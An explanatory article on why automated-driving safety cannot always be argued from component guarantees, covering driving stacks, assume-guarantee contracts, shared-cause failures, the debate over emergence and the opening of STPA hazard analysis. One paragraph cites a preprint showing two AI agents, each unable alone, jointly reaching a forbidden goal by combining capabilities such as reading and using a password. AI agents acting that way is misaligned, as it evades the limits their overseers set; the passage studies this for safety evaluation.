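# Safety as an emergent system property and the limits of component-based safety arguments for automated driving

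## Driving stacks, hazards and safety arguments

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without input from a human driver. Engineers build it from components that they can specify and test separately, such as a camera, a pedestrian detector or a brake controller. The vehicle's safety also depends on how those components interact with one another, with outside traffic and with the people who work with them, so a vehicle can crash even when every component meets its specification. Safety engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, one that belongs to the interacting whole and cannot be established by inspecting any part alone. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona after interactions of this sort among its software, its operator and the company's procedures. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States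 reached about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The term ADS comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5. An ADS can perform the entire "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle, on a sustained basis (ANSI, 2018). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is not an ADS because, although the car steers, brakes and handles junctions by itself, the driver has to watch the road and stand ready to take over.

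Most systems that do qualify drive only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions their makers built them for, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of traffic. When an ADS cannot continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Guidance for new United Nations rules, as summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot as possible examples. A driverless vehicle may also call on remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer it.

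### From sensor to brake

The driving stack is the chain of functions inside an ADS, from sensing to steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version as a pipeline. When a pedestrian steps off a kerb, cameras record colour and texture, lidar (a laser scanner) measures depth, and radar measures distance and speed even in bad weather. Localisation compares these readings with a stored map to estimate the vehicle's position and heading. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, including a box at the pedestrian's position labelled "pedestrian". Tracking joins the boxes from successive moments into one continuing object with a speed and a direction (some stacks do this inside perception). Prediction forecasts where each tracked object will go over the next several seconds. Planning combines the forecasts with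 the map and the route to produce a trajectory, the path and speed that the vehicle should follow. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

The interface between two parts is what one passes to the other, together with what each assumes about it. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a narrative review, notes that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. The planner doesn't receive the rest of the scene, including things that might have helped it, such as a ball rolling into the road ahead of a child. Errors also pass from one part to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan, which can cause a collision.

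An interface can also fail without an error in either part. Suppose a detector reports positions 0.2 seconds late, which its specification allows, and the planner treats every position as current. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the vehicle is 3 metres closer to a pedestrian ahead than the planner calculates. Both the detector and the planner would pass their own tests.

An end-to-end driver replaces the chain with one learned system that runs from sensor input to planned motion. The idea goes back at least to 1989, when a small neural network called ALVINN turned images from a camera and a laser range finder directly into steering. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that because engineers train the whole network at once, it can in principle form whatever internal description of the scene serves driving best, while a modular stack is limited to boxes and labels. But errors are harder to trace.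 Engineers can usually find and replace the faulty module in a modular stack, whereas Kapse reports that the source of an end-to-end driver's error is often hard to identify. Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy, and point to Tesla, which in 2024 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that modular stacks still dominate deployment, with hybrids emerging that keep recognisable stages but train them together. These judgments conflict less than they appear to, because much of the commercial movement concerns supervised cars, which are not ADSs.

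### Failure, unsafe behaviour, hazard and accident

In ordinary speech, people blur the distinctions between component failure, unsafe behaviour, hazard and accident. A component failure happens when a part stops meeting its specification, as when a radar goes dead or a brake valve sticks. Unsafe behaviour is something the vehicle does on the road, such as running a red light, whatever the cause. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. An accident is the loss itself, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked car.

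The definition of hazard comes from Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a hazard analysis method called STPA. One of their examples is a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. "Brake failure" is not a hazard under this definition, because it names a part and a possible cause. An analyst who starts from a list of broken parts will overlook hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power station to explain the difference between a hazard and a loss. Its engineers cannot control the wind, or perhaps the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, even if the wind carries the material away from everyone.

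Component failures, unsafe behaviour and accidents can occur separately. If one of a car's brake circuits fails, the second may still stop the car normally, preventing an accident. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 involved unsafe behaviour but no accident. According to the US accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. A count of crashes would not include this event, although children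 were boarding as the traffic went by. It is less clear which part failed, if any did, because the car stopped, sent a sensible query and acted on the answer. The investigation remains open.

Leveson and Thomas describe a more everyday case in which no component failed. A rental car company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Many people there travel by car ferry. When the ferries sailed, the parked cars moved with them, and the devices disabled the cars as designed. On arrival nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks came. That day the only loss was of transport, but a deck full of cars that cannot move is a hazard because people could die under worse conditions, such as a fire on board.

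The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, has the same structure. The landing legs unfolded as planned during the descent, and the vibration this caused in the footpad sensors was within the design specification. The sensors sent a brief signal to the computer, as required, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Introduction* that no single component failed.

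A defender of component-based engineering could fairly reply that the specifications were wrong in both cases. Had somebody written "ignore signals while the legs unfold" into the lander's software requirements, a test of the software alone would have caught the fault. Leveson and Thomas would not dispute that the specifications were wrong. They trace such cases to flaws in the engineering of the system as a whole, and note that the signal noise was expected but never reached the software requirements. The disagreement is over whether engineers can know, before an accident, which requirement is missing from which specification. To see that the lander's software needed this requirement, engineers had to consider the legs, sensors and software together.

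### What a safety argument has to connect

A safety argument, which the industry usually calls a safety case, is a structured claim that a system is acceptably safe, together with the evidence for it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes the safety case of an ADS as a hierarchy. The top claim concerns the whole vehicle and rests on successively narrower claims, the lowest of which rest directly on evidence such as test results.

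Regulators have begun to build on such arguments. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which an official of the UN body responsible expects to enter into force in January 2027. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), on the European site Connected Automated Driving, describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Manufacturers will have to give evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. In March, before the adoption, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Much therefore depends on whether the reasoning in a manufacturer's safety case is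 sound.

That reasoning draws on evidence about components and evidence about the whole vehicle, which Salay and colleagues illustrate with two sample claims from a safety case template by Bloomfield and colleagues. The first is that the object detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The second is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The template has no step that connects the detection rate to the crash rate. Salay and colleagues found the same gap in most of the earlier work they reviewed, which covered either the whole system or a single component.

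The simplest approach would be to count crashes without assessing the detector, and this works for frequent events. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, a manufacturer can support the figure of 89 per million miles by driving about 34,000 miles without one (with no events, the mileage needed for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the target rate). Deaths are much rarer, so supporting a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death, and after a large software update it is doubtful how many of the old miles still count. Engineers can test a detector on a huge stock of stored images before any vehicle is driven. Because this component evidence is cheap and available early, they would like to base as much of the safety argument on it as they can.

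Vehicles with the same 87% detection rate can behave very differently. If the detector's misses are random from one image to the next, the chance that it misses the same light in five consecutive images is 0.13 to the fifth power, or about 4 in 100,000. Since a camera delivers many images a second, the planner will nearly always receive a detection in time. Now suppose that the missed 13% are all lights with a low sun behind them. On a road that faces the sunset, the detector misses the light in every image of the approach, and the vehicle drives through unless a map or another sensor compensates.

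The harm from a missed detection also depends on position and manoeuvre. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is near and harmless when it is far away. They also describe an ADS waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the detector misses the approaching car for several frames in a row, the planner may conclude that the road is clear and begin the turn. The same misses would do no harm if the ADS were parked at the kerb. Averaging detector performance over images discards these differences.

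Reasoning from the vehicle down to the component is more familiar. Starting from the requirement that the vehicle stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues derived several requirements for the detector, among them that it locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their true position. The vehicle needs the detector to meet this requirement, but it may also need other things from other components or from how the components work together. If the analysis misses one of these needs, the derived requirements will omit it too.

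A compositional argument is an inference from the properties of components to the safety of the whole system. Engineers in many fields make this kind of inference every day, and it is sometimes sound. The question for automated driving is when a claim about the vehicle, such as a bound on crashes per mile, can be inferred from claims about its components, such as a detection rate.

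## When safety can be divided among components and when it cannot

Engineers need a rule of inference to get from claims about components to a claim about the vehicle. The basic one is the assume-guarantee rule: if component A guarantees P whenever Q holds, and component B guarantees Q, then A and B together guarantee P. For example, let A be the planner together with the brakes, B the perception software, P "the car stops short of the pedestrian", and Q "a report of the pedestrian reaches the planner within 0.3 seconds". Engineers can test A on a bench that feeds it reports on time, and test B on recorded drives. If both behave as the tests suggest, P follows, and engineers don't have to try every combination of the two on the road.

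Researchers write the first premise as ⟨Q⟩ A ⟨P⟩. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), a paper on automating such proofs, defines the formula as true if every system that contains A and satisfies Q also satisfies P. Because this must hold for every such system, the builder of A doesn't need to know what else the car will contain. But the rule covers only systems whose parts interact through the points included in the model, so it may not cover a program that slows down the computer A runs on.

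A contract states what a component guarantees and the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed representing each component by a set of contracts, which could cover its timing, for example, as well as its function. The commercial motive is to let a manufacturer subcontract the design of subsystems and still be sure that they will fit together, as Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) describe in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*. Subsystems often don't fit together, and Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, cites recent recalls in the car and avionics industries as a sign of how hard integration is.

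A component's guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions. If a supplier guarantees braking at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt, the guarantee does not cover ice. That brake is therefore unsuitable for a car that may drive on ice, unless something else in the car accounts for the weaker braking.

### A pedestrian 40 metres ahead

Suppose that a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and that a pedestrian is in its path 40 metres ahead. The suppliers of the parts have given these guarantees:

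| Part | Written guarantee | Distance the car covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports a pedestrian within 40 m in 0.3 s | 4.5 m |
| Planner | Orders full braking within 0.2 s of a forecast that puts someone in the car's path | 3 m |
| Brakes, response | Begin to slow the car within 0.2 s of the order | 3 m |
| Brakes, force | Slow the car at 6 m/s² | 18.75 m |

The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 225/12, or 18.75 metres. The car needs 29.25 metres in total and has 40, so the argument holds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles, uses the same kind of arithmetic.

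Abadi and Lamport's *Composing Specifications* states the general form of this argument as the Composition Principle, which has three conditions. Each component must meet its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. Each assumption must follow from the other components' guarantees and from what engineers assume about the outside world. Together, the guarantees must imply the claim about the whole system. Testing components separately gives evidence that each meets its guarantee, and the arithmetic in the table shows that the guarantees are enough to stop the car. To check the assumptions, somebody has to compare documents to see whether the perception component's guarantee covers what the planner assumes.

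Now suppose that the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, and that the perception software keeps switching between the labels "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The tracking software treats each new label as a new object and discards the old object's history, as the software in Uber's test vehicle did in 2018, so the planner has no usable forecast of the object's path until the label settles. If this delays braking by 1 second, the car travels another 15 metres and needs 44.25 metres in total to stop. It hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

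Every supplier can show that its part met its guarantee. Perception reported a pedestrian after 0.3 seconds, the planner ordered full braking within 0.2 seconds of the forecast, and the brakes responded on time and with the promised force. The error is in how the contracts were combined. Whoever drew up the argument assumed that reporting a pedestrian included supplying a forecast that persists when the object's label changes, but no document contained that guarantee.

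Adding a requirement that tracking keep an object's history when its label changes would repair the argument. A looser requirement would also work. The design has 10.75 metres to spare, which the car covers in about 0.7 seconds, so any shorter interruption is harmless. Engineers can't find this limit by studying perception alone, because it depends on the car's speed, brakes and sensor range. They have to work it out for the whole car before they can give it to the perception team as a requirement.

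### When components rely on each other

In the example, the promises run one way, from perception to the planner to the brakes, but real stacks contain loops. Suppose the planner steers gently as long as the position estimate is accurate, and the estimate stays accurate as long as the steering is gentle, because a skid upsets the sensors that measure the car's motion. Using each promise to justify the other is circular reasoning. Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that their Composition Principle contains such a circle and is not always valid. *A Logical View of Composition* treats the two-component version, which can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

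The circular rule can fail for promises that something will eventually happen. Two cars face each other at a junction, and each has the contract "if the other car eventually goes, I eventually go". If both wait forever, neither breaks its contract, because the other car never goes. Yet the rule concludes that both go.

Mutual dependence between components is less of a problem when each promises that something will never happen. Computer scientists call such promises safety properties, a narrower use of the word "safety": if a system breaks one, it does so at a definite moment. A promise to steer gently is an example. Suppose the car starts at rest with an accurate estimate, and each component keeps its promise at every moment as long as the other has kept its own up to the moment before. Then neither component can be the first to break its promise, so neither ever does. This circular reasoning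 is sound because each promise depends only on whether the other was kept earlier.

Abadi and Lamport later wrote this condition into the contract itself in *Conjoining Specifications*, which requires a guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. Their earlier form, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", allowed a component to break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if its surroundings broke the assumption afterwards. For example, a planner could break its guarantee by swerving, and the contract would still hold if the resulting skid ruined the position estimate the planner relied on.

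Guarantees that something will eventually happen need different fixes. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes a rule by Stark for guarantees that don't depend on each other in a circle, and a rule by McMillan for circles in which some of the dependencies involve a delay. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), on computer networks, puts time explicitly into the assumptions. In a car, the usual fix is a deadline. "Brakes within 0.2 seconds" is a safety property, because after 0.2 seconds the brakes either have or have not responded, while "brakes eventually" is not. The circle must also contain a real delay, because if two components react to each other in the same instant, there is no earlier moment on which to base the argument.

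Circular assume-guarantee rules also have a limit that no added condition removes. Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no sound rule of this kind can prove every true conclusion, so a sound rule will fail to prove some safe designs safe. Lamport had doubts about the labour compositional proofs involve, and subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder".

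From these results, engineers working on automated driving know fairly well which forms of the inference are valid. When a valid form yields a false conclusion about a car, at least one premise is false, and the difficulty is finding out which.

### Failure rates multiply only when failures are independent

Nobody can promise that a detector never misses a pedestrian, so the guarantees in a driving stack are mostly failure rates. Suppose a car has a camera-based detector, a lidar-based detector and a separate emergency braking system, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. The pedestrian is in danger only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, this happens once in a billion encounters (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

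Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once, such as dense spray from a lorry. That cause produces a triple failure in one encounter in 10,000. The remaining failures, which are independent, add less than one triple failure per billion encounters. In a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, a triple failure would occur about once every three years under the first calculation and 100 times a day under the second.

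Extra safeguards don't help much when failures share a cause. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind, exposed to the same spray, would make the failure rate calculated by assuming independence a thousand times lower, but the rate that includes shared causes would stay at one in 10,000. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable would cut that rate tenfold, if the shared fraction of failures stayed at a tenth.

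Component tests cannot show which of the two calculations applies. The chance that all three components fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, times the chance that the third fails given that both others have. Testing the components separately gives the first of these numbers, but only the overall failure rates of the second and third components. If we know only that each component has a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000.

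Engineers can narrow this range without waiting for a billion encounters. They can collect cases in which the camera-based detector failed and check whether the lidar-based detector failed too. If the lidar-based detector worked in all of 300 such cases, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of camera failures. Collecting 300 camera failures takes about 300,000 encounters, which is feasible, and the result would support a joint failure rate of at most about one in 100,000. However, this is evidence about the two detectors together, and it holds only for the weather and streets in which the team gathered the cases.

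Shared causes can also be hard to spot in simple designs. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) examines the self-checking pair, a common arrangement in safety-critical equipment. Two identical processors perform the same calculation, a checker compares the results, and the pair shuts down if they differ. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. He began with no assumptions. Each time the program found a way for the pair to deliver a wrong answer, he added an assumption that ruled it out. After he had added four, the program confirmed that the pair works if all four hold.

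Two of the assumptions concerned double faults, which one may dismiss as improbable. Another concerned two healthy processors that receive different wrong inputs and happen to reach the same result. Rushby removed this assumption by changing the design so that each processor also sends its input to the checker. The last was that when both processors receive the same input, the input is correct. If both receive the same wrong value, they produce the same wrong result and the checker passes it on, so duplicating the processors does not protect against a fault upstream of both.

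Researchers have extended assume-guarantee rules to random behaviour. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) includes a circular rule that relies on fairness conditions, which exclude runs where some part waits forever for its turn. Such proofs cover only the dependence between components that the model includes. In the standard model, separate components make their random choices independently, so engineers have to add any shared cause as its own component, which they can do only for causes they have thought of.

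### What "emergent" means

Complexity scientists use "emergent" much as safety engineers do, for a property of the whole that none of its elements has. In *Emergent Behaviour*, Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) apply the word to air transport, whose elements include pilots, controllers, machines and procedures.

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats safety as an emergent property and distinguishes it from reliability, the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't tell from the valve alone whether a chemical plant is acceptably safe. Leveson holds that statements about the "safety of the valve" mean nothing without information about where the plant uses it. Similarly, a gun may be both safe and reliable when fired in an empty desert, but firing it in a crowded shopping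 centre is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable. In her driving example, a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop the car in that distance. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

These examples show that a component is safe or unsafe only in a context. A compositional argument may still work, because a contract can specify that context. For example, the contract "slows the car at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt from speeds up to 15 m/s" describes both the brake and the conditions it operates in.

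Leveson argues that engineers who study parts separately assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, that no feedback loops link the parts, and that the interactions are simple enough to study apart from the parts' own behaviour. Much of physics meets these conditions. Other systems, such as a gas, have so many similar parts that averages describe them well. Leveson places complex software in a third class, with too many interactions for complete analysis and too much structure for averages. A driving stack fits her description, and its actions change its own inputs. When the planner brakes, the car's nose dips and the cameras' view shifts, and a pedestrian who sees the car slow down may start to walk.

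Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, turned the distinction into mathematics. They defined composable and emergent behaviour for formal specifications. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the scheme. An analyst looks for a local goal for each component such that the local goals, taken together, are equivalent to the safety goal of the system. If G stands for the system's goal and G1 to Gn for the local ones, G is composable when

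G = G1 and G2 and … and Gn.

If the local goals fall short, the equivalence needs a further element X, which may be unknown:

G = G1 and G2 and … and Gn and X.

The goal is then emergent, but engineers can still divide part of it among the components, and they try to make X as small as possible. Rushby expects an X because "no collision" can be a goal for a car, but "collision" has no meaning for a brake or a steering motor. In the bicycle example, X was the requirement that tracking survive a change of label.

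To find local goals, Black and Koopman used a method from their 2008 paper, *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies*. The method traces which components affect a safety goal, directly or indirectly, and they had tried it on a lift system and a semi-autonomous car. In the 2009 study, they derived goals for the car's key subsystems, then ran an implementation of the vehicle while monitoring both system and subsystem goals. The subsystem monitors detected some of the violations of system goals. In other cases, the vehicle violated a system goal but no subsystem monitor detected a violation, and Black and Koopman took this as a sign that the subgoals did not fully make up the original goal. Monitoring at both levels also exposed some safety-related errors that human testers might have missed.

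The experiment shows that a careful decomposition of a real vehicle's safety goals can leave something out. It covered one vehicle and one set of subgoals, and it can't show whether the gap existed because no set of local subgoals would have been enough or because the analysts missed a set that would have been.

Rushby finds the scheme too simple, with an impoverished account of how local goals combine when components interact. The worked example partly supports him. If perception took 0.4 seconds instead of the guaranteed 0.3, the car would still stop, because the design has 0.7 seconds to spare. The local goal would fail while the system goal held, so the two sides of the equation are not equivalent. A safety argument needs only the local goals to imply the system goal. The local goals are also usually conditional, since what the planner can guarantee depends on what perception delivers.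 A bare list of goals joined by "and" omits these dependencies.

Rushby starts with a system whose engineers have proved the properties of every component and the stated requirements P, Q and R for the whole. In operation, the system then violates a property S that nobody thought to state. Trying to prove S would have revealed the problem. Rushby suggests that S is often hard to anticipate because it needs vocabulary that applies only to the whole system, as "traffic jam" applies to a road full of cars but not to any single car.

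### Whether "emergent" just means "unspecified"

One could answer that a property is emergent only until someone explains it, and that the word just marks an incomplete specification. Rushby leans this way himself. He suspects that emergence, as applied to failures, is "more glitter than substance", and he traces all such failures to ignorance of the requirements, of how each component can behave or of how the components interact. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until somebody adds to the model of a driver the rule that, in heavy traffic, faster cars cannot overtake slower ones and have to brake. More refined models even predict the phantom jams that form without an obstacle.

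Like the Mars Polar Lander, the bicycle example fits this view, because in each case one added requirement on a single component would have closed the gap. The sceptic asks in what sense safety was ever a property of the whole alone if it can always be divided among components afterwards.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), a preprint about AI agents rather than cars, proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may reach it together when the goal requires a capability from each. For example, one agent can read a password and the other can use it. This shows only that it is not enough to check whether each agent can reach the goal alone. Recording which partial capabilities each agent contributes, and then examining the combinations, would expose the danger. That is again a more complete specification, so the proof does not refute the sceptic's position.

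Leveson also concedes much of this. Her standard example of an emergent property is the shape of an apple, which can eventually be explained in terms of the apple's cells. She does not claim that a car's behaviour is independent of its parts. The two sides still differ on the question raised by the lander, which is whether engineers can find the missing requirement before the accident.

The best evidence that safety can be divided among components comes from cases where engineers found the missing assumptions in advance, as in Rushby's work on the self-checking pair. A program found the assumptions and proved that no others were necessary. This was possible because the model was tiny, with only two processors, a part that distributes the input, and a checker that Rushby, for simplicity, assumed to be perfect. The list of assumptions was complete for the model but did not cover anything Rushby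 had left out of it. Nobody has a model of a city street good enough for a similar proof to be worth much.

Rushby accepts this limit. He argues that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself, while all analysis works on simplified descriptions. He therefore expects widespread emergent misbehaviour, though he dislikes the mystique of the word "emergent". He also notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aeroplanes and engines, not components on their own, because it has to consider how the components behave together in a particular aircraft.

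Stoop (2016), in *Safety*, also disputes the claim that safety is emergent. He objects that people who make this claim expect to discover safety in operation, whereas he considers it primarily an inherent property that designers should build in from the concept phase on. Hazards that they neglect at that stage later "manifest themselves as emergent properties in practice". His clearest case is the stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over a wing at too steep an angle and the wing loses lift. A stall killed the gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896. Stalls still cause airline accidents, and Stoop blames design features that have persisted for decades, including the lack of a direct indicator of the wing's angle to the air in commercial aircraft. Describing such an accident as the unforeseeable product of a complex system would excuse the designers.

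The criticism is fair for such hazards. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, and a crash is not emergent just because engineers forgot this. But Stoop's other cases support Leveson's view at least as well as his own. On the high-speed railway between Amsterdam and Brussels, a Dutch audit counted 16 parties, each pursuing the goals in its own contract. The new trains passed every European certification procedure, but ran for 40 days in all before the railways sent them back to Italy. In that time, snow tore off a metal plate and a battery pack caught fire. Stoop judges that the line proved safe but neither available nor reliable, so this is not a safety failure. It is still a good example of certified parts that did not make a working system, and Stoop's remedy, a systems architect who oversees the entire railway, is the one Leveson would propose.

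Stoop and Leveson both want designers to treat safety as a matter for the whole system from the start, and they disagree largely about vocabulary. Used carefully, "emergent" means only that engineers cannot assess a component's safety without a description of its surroundings, and that they have no general way to know whether the description is complete. This does not imply that component evidence is worthless or that accidents are impossible to foresee.

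### How the inference breaks

An argument that a vehicle is safe because its components are safe can fail when an assumption is unmet or unstated, a property is missing, or failures share a cause. Each of these four problems needs a different remedy.

An unmet assumption is a written assumption that turns out to be false during operation. If the brake contract assumes a dry road and the car meets a slippery one that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car in the worked example needs 48 metres to stop instead of 29. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson recounts that the captain could only assume that the crew had closed the doors, because he could not see them from the wheelhouse and no light there showed their position. Engineers can arrange to check a known assumption while the system runs.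 Rushby suggests monitors that treat a component as failed when its assumptions no longer hold. A car that measures the grip of the road can also slow down in advance, and at 13 metres per second it would stop in about 37 metres on the slippery road.

An unstated assumption, such as the one about labels, is harder to monitor because it appears in no document. Rushby describes how adding a component to a working system can introduce one. Engineers prove that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, some behaviour of C disturbs the interaction between A and B, and P fails although every component meets its specification. In a car, C might be a logging program that takes up processing time on the same computer as perception.

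Aircraft designers guard against such disturbances by partitioning, which gives each function protected memory, computing time and network access, as if it had its own computer. Engineers can then add a component without disturbing the properties they have already proved, so partitioning is among the strongest reasons to trust a compositional argument. However, it does not prevent effects that travel through the physical machine. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres could damage its fuel tanks. Similarly, a nozzle that cleans a car's lidar could wet a camera lens.

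Unstated assumptions are also common between teams. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) report on a German research project with four automated prototype vehicles. The researchers wanted components to pass on indicators of their performance, such as the uncertainty of a pedestrian detector, but it was often unclear which information the teams needed from these interfaces. They recommend documents that fix the data, its meaning and its timing. Contracts often omit the meaning, as happened with the word "reports" in the pedestrian example. Schubert and colleagues also found that systematic analyses often suffer from implicit assumptions that an expert on the particular function may notice, so they combine top-down analysis with bottom-up interviews.

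A missing property is a requirement on the whole vehicle that nobody stated. Suppose a robotaxi's makers have proved that it never hits anyone in its path. It pulls up beside a cycle lane and unlocks its doors, and a passenger opens one in front of a cyclist. Every component met its contract, and the vehicle still had the property that the contracts were meant to secure. Better interfaces between components would not have helped, because the requirements did not cover this hazard. To find missing requirements, engineers have to start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the states of the vehicle and its surroundings that could lead to them.

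With a shared cause, unlike the other three, every statement about the components can be true, including their failure rates, and multiplying those rates will still give the wrong probability of the components failing together. A contract for a single component doesn't naturally record whether that component's failures coincide with another's. Designers can reduce the overlap by using sensors that work on different physical principles, separate power supplies and software from separate teams, and by testing the safeguards together in the conditions where each is weakest. But vehicles in one fleet usually run the same software, so a single flaw can defeat the same safeguard in all of them on the same day.

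## How STPA finds hazards that no single component contains

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method of searching for missing requirements. The analyst starts from the losses and works down through the commands that pass between managers, staff, software and machinery, looking for circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's account of why accidents happen.

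### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly treat an accident as a chain of events. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people. Engineers can break the chain with, for example, a corrosion-resistant lining or a wall around the tank. But every link is something that goes wrong, so the model cannot represent an accident in which all the parts work as specified.

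STAMP treats accidents as failures of control. A system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. If airlines could choose any route and time, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so air traffic controllers enforce the constraint on all of them together. Control includes software that commands a brake, as well as maintenance procedures, laws and insurance. It can fail because of a broken part or because of miscommunication between two working parts. STAMP therefore treats accidents caused by chains of failures as a special case.

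The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A controller, such as the planner in a driverless car, sends commands to a controlled process, here the car's motion. Sensors return feedback, such as the car's new speed and a pedestrian's position. The controller uses this feedback to form its process model, a belief about the state of the controlled process. Leveson and Thomas use "belief" for software as well as for people. Decision rules then choose the next command based on that belief, so a car with perfect brakes and sensible rules can still hit a pedestrian whom its planner has classified as a shadow.

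In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air, would not deploy without that signal. The pilots were short of runway and expected the reversers to work as usual, so they applied high engine power. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. Both the reverser system's model of the aircraft and the pilots' model of the reverser system were wrong.

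Missing feedback can do damage on a smaller scale. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survive in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it comes to a stop. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than necessary. Adding the dip to the software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, the fix an engineer would have chosen by looking only at the pedals.

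Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. According to Thomas, accidents happen when these conditions are not met. In a driverless car, the planner must aim to avoid people and be able to brake, sense a person, and predict where that person will go. A bench test of the brakes covers only one of these conditions, the ability to brake.

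### Losses and hazards

Suppose the car from the earlier stopping example is carrying a passenger along a city street when a person crosses mid-block, away from any marked crossing. The car is again travelling at 15 metres per second, and it again brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay.

In the first step of STPA, the analyst defines the purpose of the analysis by deciding which losses to prevent and where the system ends. A loss is the loss of anything that the stakeholders value, so it can include a failed journey or a damaged reputation as well as a death. For the crossing, three losses are enough:

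- L1: death or injury
- L2: damage to the car or other property
- L3: loss of transport, for the passenger or for other people in the street

The system should include whatever its designers and operators can influence. Here that means the car, its software, the remote staff and the company that runs the service. The person crossing, the weather and the other traffic are outside it.

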